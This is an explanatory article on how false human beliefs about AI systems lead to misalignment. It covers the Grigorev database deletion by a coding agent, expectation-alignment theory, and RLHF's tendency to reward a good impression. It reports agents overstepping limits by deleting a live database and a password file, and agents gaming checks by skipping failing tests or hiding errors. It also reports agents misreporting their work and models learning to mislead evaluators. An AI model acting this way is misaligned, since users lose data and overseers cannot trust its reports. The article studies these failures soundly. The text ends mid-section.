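# Errors in the Human's Model of the AI as a Source of Misalignment

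## What people believe about an AI and where those beliefs matter

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on beliefs about it. They word requests based on how they expect the system to interpret them, judge its work based on what they think it did, and decide how closely to watch it based on how reliable they think it is. When one of these beliefs is false, the outcome can be bad even though the system did what its user asked. Such outcomes are misalignment in the broad sense that the AI's behaviour departs from what the people it serves want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for a model that acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Researchers disagree over whether a mistaken human belief creates a separate kind of misalignment.

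*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database through such a belief. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on the user's behalf), to set up a second website on the cloud infrastructure of his first. He managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases and keeps a list, called the state file, of everything it has created. The state file was still on his old laptop, so on the new one Terraform started with an empty list and began to build duplicates of everything.

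Grigorev stopped it. In an interview with the incident-management company Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled telling the agent to delete only the duplicates, to leave the live site alone and to show him a list first. He then brought over an archive containing the old state file, and did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent proposed running a single command, "terraform destroy", instead of deleting the duplicates one by one. He agreed, thinking that the state file still listed only duplicates, but it now listed the live site. The command deleted the database and its nightly backups.

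The agent ran a command that its user, Grigorev, had approved. The command also went against his earlier instruction to leave the live site alone, so the agent was not simply obeying him. But Grigorev does not blame the agent, and he would hardly have approved the command if he had known what was in the folder. He wrongly believed that the agent had left the state file unchanged and that its next command would remove only duplicates. Some of his other mistakes had nothing to do with AI, such as assuming that the state file was in cloud storage and that backups survive the deletion of a database. (Amazon's cloud division had kept a hidden copy and restored it about a day later.)

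### Four kinds of belief

The human's model of the AI is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict an AI. Psychologists call this a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation of a system that people build through interaction, shaped by their prior knowledge and expectations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) says a good mental model helps a user interpret and predict a system, mentally simulate how it works and know its limits. Research on recommendation systems, reviewed in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), distinguishes functional models of how one could use a system from structural models of how it works inside. Someone with no structural model or engineering knowledge may still predict an AI well.

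The beliefs concern what the AI wants, what it can do, what it has just done and what it will do next.

"Wants" is shorthand for the goals that the AI's behaviour serves, and implies nothing about feelings. Developers often build or train an agent to maximise a reward function, a numerical score of states or actions, but the function does not reliably show what the trained agent pursues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, though anyone who had watched only the training would have said that the agent wanted the coin.

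Beliefs about what an AI can do cover its skill, knowledge and access. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent cannot read the files named in ".gitignore", a list of files to keep out of a project's shared history. Programmers often list files with passwords there. But an agent may be able to read them, and the programmer may then unknowingly send secrets to an outside company.

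Users often have only an agent's own account of what it has just done. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. In 679 of them, about one in ten, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating.

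A belief about what the AI will do next is a belief about its policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. It usually rests on the other three, as Grigorev's did, but correcting each belief takes different evidence. From a log of commands, he could have learned what had happened to the state file, but little about how the agent weighs an old instruction against a new approval.

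People hold some of these beliefs before they see an AI perform. In *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate, after each set, how many they had got right and how many another person or an AI system had. The third of workers who never saw any results credited the AI with an average of 3.0 more correct answers than themselves, and another human with 0.8 more. Workers who did see results adjusted their estimates mainly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The experiment dates from January 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed. The more durable finding is that people start with an expectation and correct it through experience, provided that they see how the AI performed.

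### Four points where an error takes effect

A false belief does harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose a developer's program fails some of its automated tests, and the developer gives the problem to a coding agent.

A developer who tells an AI agent to "make the failing tests pass" leaves out "by repairing the program" because no other way of doing it comes to mind. A colleague would understand the request that way. But when a Reddit user whose account Mittal and colleagues collected made this request, the agent attached a "skip" marker to the tests, which tells the testing tool to pass over them. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that objectives generally go wrong this way. People choose an instruction by imagining what the agent will do with it, so an error in the imagined agent becomes an error in the instruction, a problem later called expectation alignment.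 Beliefs also affect how much people spell out. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) wrote open-ended briefs for human colleagues and rigid, prescriptive ones for an AI, in line with their assumptions about its reasoning, agency, knowledge and capacity.

Next the developer gives feedback. The agent reports that no tests fail now, and the developer clicks the thumbs-up. Such clicks can be used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. Usually, people rate or compare outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training shifts the AI's policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The developer gave the thumbs-up in the belief that the agent had made a repair, but it had skipped the tests. Training on that click makes the agent more likely to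 skip tests again.

Dragan, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a parallel case in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only that there is a table, and approves. Dragan's case is hypothetical, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that answers were correct without making the answers correct more often. An error in training feedback also affects more people than a badly worded request, because other people will use the trained model.

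The third point is delegation, where the developer decides which tasks to hand over, to which agent and with what permissions. These choices depend mostly on beliefs about ability. Delegation is becoming more common: Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which the share of Claude Code interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. Yet the opinions that even regular users rely on to choose an agent seem easy to change with a few pages of evidence about their own work. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed recorded work sessions from 16 users of coding agents with three different agents, while a language model played the part of the user. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. The replays were simulations, however, and nobody checked whether the new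 rankings were better.

Last, the developer decides whether to check the result, or to stop the agent while it is working. Grigorev saw the destroy command run and did not intervene, because he believed he knew what it would delete. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people relied on AI so much that they no longer reviewed its code at all. Developers have reason to check only where they expect to find something, and the worst failures may be the hardest for them to find. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 types of failure, and the users tended to think the more serious types were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as both severe and hard to notice. However, they were rating written scenarios, many of which they had never experienced, and people may simply find hidden failures more alarming.

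Delegating work to an AI can also erode the knowledge people need to check it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users found a coding agent more helpful than a chatbot but recognised that they understood the resulting work less well. They still preferred the agent to the chatbot, though most liked being able to switch between the two even more.

### Trust, reliance and errors in both directions

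Engineers who study automation distinguish between trusting a system and relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or letting it act. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A developer with a deadline may ship code from an agent that they do not trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, and heavy use of a product is weak evidence that its users trust it.

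Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. A developer is well calibrated about a coding agent if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which they give a 70% chance of success. Lee and See use the word more loosely to mean the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not. It has drawn most of the attention, notably in research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. Distrust leads to disuse, as in Lee and See's example of a paper mill whose operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

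A person can trust an AI too little and then too much within an hour. Before anything had gone wrong, Claude Code advised Grigorev to put the new site in a separate Terraform project, which would have kept the old one out of reach. He overruled it to save money. Later, he gave too much weight to its proposal to run the destroy command. Descriptions of him as simply overtrusting, including his own, leave out that he had first given its advice too little weight.

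*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) finds the same mixture among users of AI assistants. Some assume that a fluent system can work out goals they never stated, while others type generic commands into a system that could have helped in a very specific way. Sometimes the AI itself causes the underestimate. One user in the Reddit material of Mittal and colleagues had an agent that said it couldn't send email, although it was connected to Gmail. The survey participants rated this type of failure among the least serious, which is understandable, since an AI can't do damage on a task it is never given. But underestimating an AI does waste time. Another Reddit user supervised most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. The supervision may have been warranted, since that agent often strayed from its instructions, but it would be unnecessary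 with a more reliable one.

### The reverse error

AI alignment research has paid far more attention to the opposite error, in which the AI has a wrong model of the human. Dragan came to the field from work on robots that infer which object a person wants by watching the person move. Such a system errs when it mistakes a person's ignorance or clumsiness for a preference. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a driver begins to change lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot, and an intelligent braking system should not conclude that the driver wants to hit that car.

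An AI with a wrong model of the human needs to understand people better. If the human's model of the AI is wrong, either the person has to learn more about the AI or the AI has to behave and describe itself in ways that people can predict. Even an AI that understood human values perfectly could cause harm if a user misjudged what it was about to do.

The two errors interact when an AI has to interpret what a misinformed person says. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a household robot whose owner asks for tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb it, and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The owner does not know that the robot cannot climb. A robot that knew of this false belief could work out what the owner expected the plan to achieve and look for another way to reach the good leaves. To understand its owner, the robot needs a model of the owner's model of it. *A Mental-Model Centric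 Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) therefore uses a separate symbol for people's beliefs about when an AI will fail.

### From cockpits to AI alignment

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, took the idea of a mental model from cognitive psychology. Some of the clearest cases come from aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summarised years of work with airline crews whose aircraft largely flew themselves. Pilots describing incidents kept asking "What is it doing now?" They also asked what the automation would do next and why it had done what it did. Woods and Sarter traced these questions to a gap between the crew's understanding and what the automation was set up to do, was doing and was about to do. Crews noticed the gap when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have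 levelled off, which was sometimes too late to recover. They seldom noticed it from their displays. Grigorev, similarly, learned of his mistake when he refreshed the website and it did not load.

They argue that such surprises are most likely when automation acts without having just been instructed to, when users have gaps in their mental models, and when the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. An autopilot of the 1990s had a fixed set of modes that a pilot could in principle learn, but coding agents interpret open-ended requests in ordinary language. Grigorev was also running his agent in a mode that skipped requests for permission.

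Alignment researchers took up the idea in the 2020s. Mechergui and Sreedharan observed in 2023 that work on value alignment had focused on the difficulty of writing a good reward function and left out the user's beliefs about the agent. They removed that difficulty by studying an agent with simple goals in a fully predictable world, and showed that the user's request could still fail to match what the user wanted.

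## Stating a goal with a mistaken picture of the agent

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe goal alignment in a simple world where a state is a list of facts, such as "the tea is ready", and each action has preconditions and fixed effects on the list. A person who gives the agent a goal has a domain model, a belief about which actions the agent can take and what they do, which may differ from the agent's true domain. A stated goal is misaligned if the agent could achieve it through some sequence of actions without achieving everything the person wants. For example, "make tea" is misaligned because the household robot could use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

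This definition does not mention the person's beliefs, so it also fits someone who knows the robot well and forgot to ask for good leaves. But Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that people leave many things out because of what they believe, and that trying harder to remember would not bring these things to mind. Nobody who asks for tea adds that it should contain water, because they cannot imagine making it any other way. The robot would therefore learn little by asking "Is that all you want?", but it could ask whether tea without water would be acceptable.

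The robot chooses its questions by starting from the plan the person suggests, even if it cannot follow that plan itself. It simulates the plan in the person's domain model and lists every fact that holds at the end. This list must include everything the person wants. If the robot can make all of these facts true with its own plan, it asks nothing. Otherwise it asks about single facts, using detours in the person's plan as a clue to which ones matter. For example, someone who would accept any tea would not ask the robot to fetch a ladder. The robot needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. In the five problems about stacking blocks, it avoided very few questions, and in one of them it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7.

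### Rewards and expectations

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) moved to a setting where actions can have uncertain results and the person states a reward function instead of a goal. A domain now consists of states, actions, the probability of each action's results, a starting state and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The person's domain model and the true domain have the same states but may differ in the actions and their results.

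An expectation set represents what the person wants. Each expectation constrains the occupancy frequency of certain states, which is the expected number of times the agent visits them, with later visits discounted. "Avoid the unsafe state" requires a frequency of zero, while "Go to the safe state" requires only a frequency above zero, so any chance of reaching the safe state satisfies it.

A reward function is human-sufficient if, in the person's model of the domain, every policy they think the agent might choose meets all their expectations. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if, in the true domain, at least one optimal policy (one that earns the highest expected reward) breaks at least one of those expectations. A reward function can therefore seem correct to the person who wrote it and still fail in use. The gap between expected and actual behaviour is called an expectation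 mismatch.

The person may be wrong about what the agent's actions do, which policy it will choose, or whether that policy meets the expectations, since people reason badly about probabilities. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out slips such as a bug in the reward code. They also assume that the agent maximises its reward, an assumption that fails for the agent that ignored the moved coin.

(The name has a second use. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, a 2026 paper, is about whether chatbot answers give users what they hoped for, and does not involve a person's model of the agent.)

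### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate the account with an agent that can press one of two switches. Switch A leads to an unsafe end state and switch B to a safe one, and the agent cannot act after reaching either state. A supervisor wants the agent to end up safe but mistakenly believes that switch A leads to the safe state.

They use this example to prove their Theorem 1, which states that for some pairs of domains and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. They argue that the supervisor will accept only a reward that makes pressing A the best choice, and the agent will then press A and end up in the unsafe state. If the reward made both switches equally good, the agent might still press A, which is also a failure under the definition.

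The argument works if the supervisor rewards pressing a switch, but not if the supervisor rewards the agent only for being in the safe state. That reward is human-sufficient because the best policy in the supervisor's model is to press A, which leads to safety there. In the true domain, the best policy is to press B, which also leads to safety, so the same reward works even if the supervisor never discovers the mistake.

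Read literally, the formalism allows no reward in the safe state, because rewards attach to pairs of a state and an action, and the agent has no actions in an end state. But Mechergui and Sreedharan calculate how often the agent visits a state by adding up the actions it takes there. A state without actions would have a frequency of zero, so no policy in either domain could meet the expectation of reaching safety. The usual repair is to add a do-nothing action to each end state. This lets the state have a nonzero frequency, but it also means that doing nothing in the safe state can carry a reward. Moreover, Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states alone in their own experiments.

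The two-switch example therefore does not prove the theorem, but the theorem is still true. It holds trivially whenever the agent cannot do what the person wants, and it can also hold when the agent can. Suppose a supervisor wants a prize draw that either Ann or Ben could win. The supervisor believes that switch A draws at random and switch B always picks Ann. In fact, A always picks Ben and B draws at random. Let *p* and *q* be the rewards for pressing A and B, and let *m* and *n* be the discounted rewards for a win by Ann and by Ben.

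- For the supervisor to expect A, the reward must satisfy *p* + (*m* + *n*)/2 > *q* + *m*, which simplifies to *p* − *q* > (*m* − *n*)/2.
- For the agent to press B, the reward must satisfy *q* + (*m* + *n*)/2 > *p* + *n*, which simplifies to *p* − *q* < (*m* − *n*)/2.

No numbers satisfy both conditions, even though rewards for outcomes are allowed. A tie does not help, because the agent might then press A.

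Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the theorem rules out inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a single true reward, valid in both the intended and the actual environment. No such reward exists in the prize draw, but that case is contrived, since few people want an agent to leave an outcome to chance. A suitable reward does exist in the two-switch case, which has a more practical lesson about how people state what they want. Rewarding the outcome instead of the press protects a supervisor from a mistake about the wiring. Yet people often do something like rewarding the press. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite research showing that people write strategies into their rewards as well as goals.

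### What the person thinks cannot happen

Rewarding the outcome does not keep the agent out of a bad state that the person believes to be impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a robot that jumps onto a table. Suppose someone wants a robot to fetch a mug and would be horrified to see the robot on the table, but assumes that it can't get up there. A reward for fetching the mug is human-sufficient in the person's domain model, because every route in that model runs along the floor. But if the quickest route in the true domain crosses the table, the reward is misspecified.

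A reward that works in both domains is easy to find here, so explaining this failure doesn't require a theorem about missing rewards. Adding a penalty for being on the table is enough. The person would accept the penalty, since it changes nothing in their model, but for the same reason they would not think to add it. They also cannot list everything they believe is impossible.

People also leave out what they consider unavoidable. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) imagine a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist would like to see the river and the city centre, but doesn't say so because they don't know the city has a metro and expect to cross the river and walk through the centre anyway. An agent that knows about the metro may send the tourist underground. Tulli and colleagues call a state that lies on every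 route to the goal a bottleneck. Their agent treats the bottlenecks in the person's model as things the person may want, and looks for a route that passes through all of them. If there isn't one, it asks the person whether they care about particular bottlenecks.

### Working back from the stated reward

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* handles both kinds of omission. It assumes every expectation is either a state to avoid or a state to visit, and that the person correctly works out which policies are optimal in their own model. The agent is given the stated reward and the person's domain model, but not the expectations.

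The agent finds the optimal policies for the stated reward in the person's model. If any of these policies visits a state, that state cannot be forbidden, because the person would have rejected a reward whose optimal policies could visit a forbidden state. The states that no optimal policy visits are possibly forbidden. By the same logic, every optimal policy must visit a required state, so the states that all of them visit are possibly required. The agent checks each state by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

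Next, the agent looks for a policy in the true domain that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possibly required one. If one exists, the agent follows it without asking anything. If not, it finds the policy with the smallest total violation and asks the person whether it needs to avoid or visit the states where the violations occur. A yes makes the state a firm constraint, and a no removes it from the list. The agent repeats the search until it finds a policy with no violations, shows that none exists or runs out of states to ask about.

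In the mug example, no optimal policy in the person's model crosses the table, so the table may be forbidden even though the person never mentioned it. The robot goes across the floor if it can, and asks whether it may cross the table if the floor is blocked. This works because the agent interprets the reward in light of what the person thought possible, since the reward alone contains nothing about tables.

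The method is overcautious because it treats a harmless corner of the room that the imagined robot had no reason to enter as just as suspect as the table. An appendix extends the method to people who may expect a policy that is merely good. This makes more states suspect, because a state counts as suspect if even one good enough policy avoids it.

The algorithm as printed also contains an error. For required states, it constrains the frequency of visits, plus a non-negative correction, to be at least zero. Every policy satisfies this, including one that never visits the state. The constraint needs a small positive threshold, or the agent can skip what the person wanted.

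### Tests in small grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five gridworlds, simple simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. In each, the person's model differed slightly from the truth. For instance, the person did not know about a movable walkway, or had wrong information about obstacles, doors, puddles or the paths through a maze. Each environment came in four sizes, with five random layouts per size. The table shows average results for the largest size.

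| Environment | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the inverse reward design baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The number of questions is small compared with the number of squares, which is 121 in an 11 × 11 grid. An older method that also asks questions solved no problems within the 30-minute limit. The inverse reward design baseline took less than a second, but its policies violated expectations in almost every setting.

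That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The baseline was a simplified version of inverse reward design that left out the step that infers a probability for each candidate reward. It received the same lists of possibly forbidden and possibly required states, turned them into penalties and rewards, and maximised the total. It could not ask questions, so it could not find out which states on the lists mattered. The algorithm's record of no violations follows from its design, provided the constraints work as intended.

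More importantly, no people took part. The agent received an exact copy of the person's domain model in advance, and the answers to its questions came from the ground truth. With a real user, the agent would have to estimate those beliefs, and the user might misunderstand its questions. Tulli and colleagues relax the assumption of a known model by giving their agent a set of models that the person might have. In most of their 8 × 8 grids, it asked roughly 3 questions, compared with nearly 12 for an agent that asked about every candidate, but the calculations took over five minutes. They had not yet run a study with users either.

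### Language models and written instructions

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, apply goal alignment to language models. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. In the experiments, open-weight models received formal descriptions of a planning problem as the person saw it and as it really was, along with the person's plan and some of the goals. The models had to name the remaining goals.

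None of the models asked a question unless told to, although the prompts did ask directly for an answer. When Sikes and Sreedharan had the models ask questions first, the results were mixed. With one wording of the prompt, the share of block-stacking problems that Google's Gemma got entirely right rose from 11% to 47%. With another wording, the share of planetary rover problems that Alibaba's Qwen got entirely right fell from 52% to 37%. After asking, both models more often added goals that the person did not have. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes revealed the whole list of goals and sometimes answered incorrectly. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with real users or with the strongest models.

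In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed recorded sessions with coding agents and judged about 47% of the users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In one example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in a different Python environment. Ruan and colleagues built 390 scenarios around such mistakes and found that most models gave better solutions when the prompt told them to work out the user's beliefs first. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from about 24 to 37 out of 100. Other language models wrote most of the scenario material and scored the answers, but human raters largely agreed with the scores.

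The user with the missing package is wrong about the computer, not the agent. The supervisor who mixes up the switches is arguably also wrong about the world rather than the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan's domain model covers beliefs about both the world and the agent, since what an agent can bring about depends on both. Their results therefore apply to errors in the human's model of the AI and also to many errors that would cause trouble with a human assistant.

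Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users rarely list what an agent must not touch. They asked four agents to tidy a folder that held some junk and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four deleted that file. In a larger set of scenarios, they compared prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. A written limit therefore works well, but users have a reason to write one only if they suspect that the agent might delete something like the passwords while tidying.

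Asking for permission helps here too. OpenHands, which stops to ask, went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the underlying model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three agents that carry on without asking by default. *Expectation Alignment* suggests that the agent ask only when it can't finish the job without doing something the user may not have foreseen.

Later tests confirm that agents often do more than the user asked, but don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026) found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks, using scenarios generated to bring out the behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested requests with unstated conditions, such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where nobody wants to lose files that have no backup.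 The best of 16 models, since superseded, met all the conditions in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The agents could not ask for clarification, and the test kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. None of these studies measured what users expected, so they show how often a mismatch could occur but not how many users were surprised.

Some users write more to compensate for how they expect an AI to behave. The 16 professionals in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, all early adopters of AI, expected it to "just steamroll right ahead", as one put it, so they added compulsory check-ins to their step-by-step briefs. The check-ins let the agent raise what the writer overlooked, but the detailed steps may make this harder because they tie the request to the writer's beliefs about how the work should go, much as rewarding the press of a switch does. The participants wanted an AI that would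 examine the goal and question unclear requests before starting. However, nobody tested the specifications, so the study doesn't show whether the rigid ones would have worked better than the open-ended briefs for colleagues.

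## Giving feedback with a mistaken picture of the AI

With RLHF, people can teach an AI what they want without stating a goal or writing a reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips. A person made the choices in less than an hour.

The same method failed with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved. They knew what they wanted and judged honestly, but they were wrong about what the hand had done. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

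Evaluators can also misjudge what the AI will be able to do once training ends. Someone who approves of a clip in which a car overtakes on a narrow road may assume that the trained car will be able to overtake just as well. If it can't, the feedback trains the car to attempt a manoeuvre it will get wrong.

### Crediting what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to learn from mistaken feedback by modelling the mistake. They assume that an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour, such as whether the hand grips the ball. Each feature is present in a piece of behaviour to some degree, its strength, and has a fixed value to the evaluator. The true value of the behaviour is a weighted sum:

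*G* = *t*₁*v*₁ + *t*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *t* stands for the true strength of each feature and *v* for its value. The evaluator's feedback uses the same values but replaces the true strengths with the believed ones, *b*:

*F* = *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + …

A system that has an accurate model of what the evaluator believed can infer the evaluator's values from the feedback and apply them to what really happened. Suppose there are two features, "the hand grips the ball" and "the hand hovers in front of the ball", which the evaluator values at 10 and 0 (invented numbers). The system is not given these values.

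| Clip | True strengths (grip, hover) | Believed strengths (grip, hover) | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real grip | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| B: hovering, filmed from the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| C: hovering, filmed from the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

From clips A and B alone, a system that ignores the evaluator's beliefs matches each score to what really happened and infers that gripping and hovering are both worth 10. Hovering is easier, so the hand will probably learn to hover. A system that accounts for the evaluator's belief that both clips showed a grip infers only that gripping is worth 10. It doesn't attribute clip B's score to hovering, but it also learns nothing about what hovering is worth.

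Clip C settles that, because the evaluator recognises the hovering and gives it 0. The system can now work out that clip B was worth 0 as well, although the evaluator gave it 10 and never found out about the mistake. Given all three clips, a system that ignores the evaluator's beliefs would find B and C contradictory. Using least squares, it would value hovering at 5.

### When the feedback leaves the answer open

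Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the uncertainty about the reward function that remains when the system knows the evaluator's beliefs and feedback. In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews four blocks of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator does not notice. Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the value they place on vulnerabilities never affects a score. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities therefore fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them.

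The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator sees a fifth block and notices the vulnerability in it, even if they still miss the one in the earlier block. More generally, there is no ambiguity if the true strengths in every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of the strengths that the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators therefore don't need to catch every flaw, but they must believe at least once that they have seen each kind. In the mathematics, this belief can be wrong, because the system can still learn from a false alarm about a vulnerability how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, provided it knows the alarm was false.

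All of this requires the system to have an exact model of the evaluator's features and beliefs, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with an idea they call covering. A substitute model covers the true belief model if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the true value of every behaviour and the feedback. It may use different features from the true model. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit the feedback in that model also give the right value to every behaviour.

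One example uses a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper squares from the lower ones, but cares only about how the hand and button are placed relative to each other. The substitute model treats every arrangement of hand and button as a separate feature. This alone leaves an ambiguity, because the model could reward a press in one arrangement and penalise it in the mirror image without changing any feedback. Adding the rule that mirror images have the same value removes the ambiguity, and the substitute model still covers the evaluator's own model.

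For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features, since research has found that many human concepts correspond to directions in those activations. One copy of the model would read everything the AI did. A second copy, perhaps prompted to think like an evaluator, would stand in for the evaluator. The stand-in could also be an earlier, less capable version of the model. The system would use the stand-in's activations to learn values that predict the feedback, then apply those values to the first copy's activations.

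The proposal is purely theoretical, and they call the imitation of the evaluator its most speculative part. A model that can imitate what a person says may still internally represent things the person missed. If the second copy notices the hovering in clip B, the system again credits hovering with 10. The proposal could also become circular. A belief model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but specifying it requires already knowing how good every behaviour is.

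The method also explains feedback by fixed values and mistaken beliefs, but people's feedback is often less orderly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators often construct a preference on the spot based on how a question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A belief model could misclassify this instability as a false belief about the AI.

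### Why training favours a good impression

The robot hand is an example of a general problem, because standard RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the evaluator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives another example, in which an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer and can hide error messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. If the user sees the error, the score is −5. If the assistant hides it, the user sees an empty log and may think there is an 80% chance that nothing happened and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The score is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding the error raises the score by 4 points, even though the installation still failed.

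Lang and colleagues show that this pattern is general. For any policy, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is truly worse than the best one, it still looks at least as good, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger than the best policy's. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, or underestimate it less.

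The first result is called deceptive inflation, and the hidden error is an example of it. The second is overjustification, where the AI accepts a worse outcome to make a better impression, for instance by filling the screen with logs to prove that it succeeded. Either can happen without the AI intending to deceive. The proof assumes that the AI's behaviour completely determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator's choices follow their beliefs and values apart from random noise.

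The evaluator's model of the AI matters here as much as the missing information. Lang and colleagues note that if evaluators knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its environment, apparent and true value would be equal on average, even if they saw nothing. An empty log would not reassure a user who knew that the assistant hides its errors. At the start of training, a user may be right that an empty log usually means nothing went wrong. But training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors, and as its policy changes, the belief becomes false.

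### Experiments with language models

The best-known test of this prediction is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes to check each one against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read in that time. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

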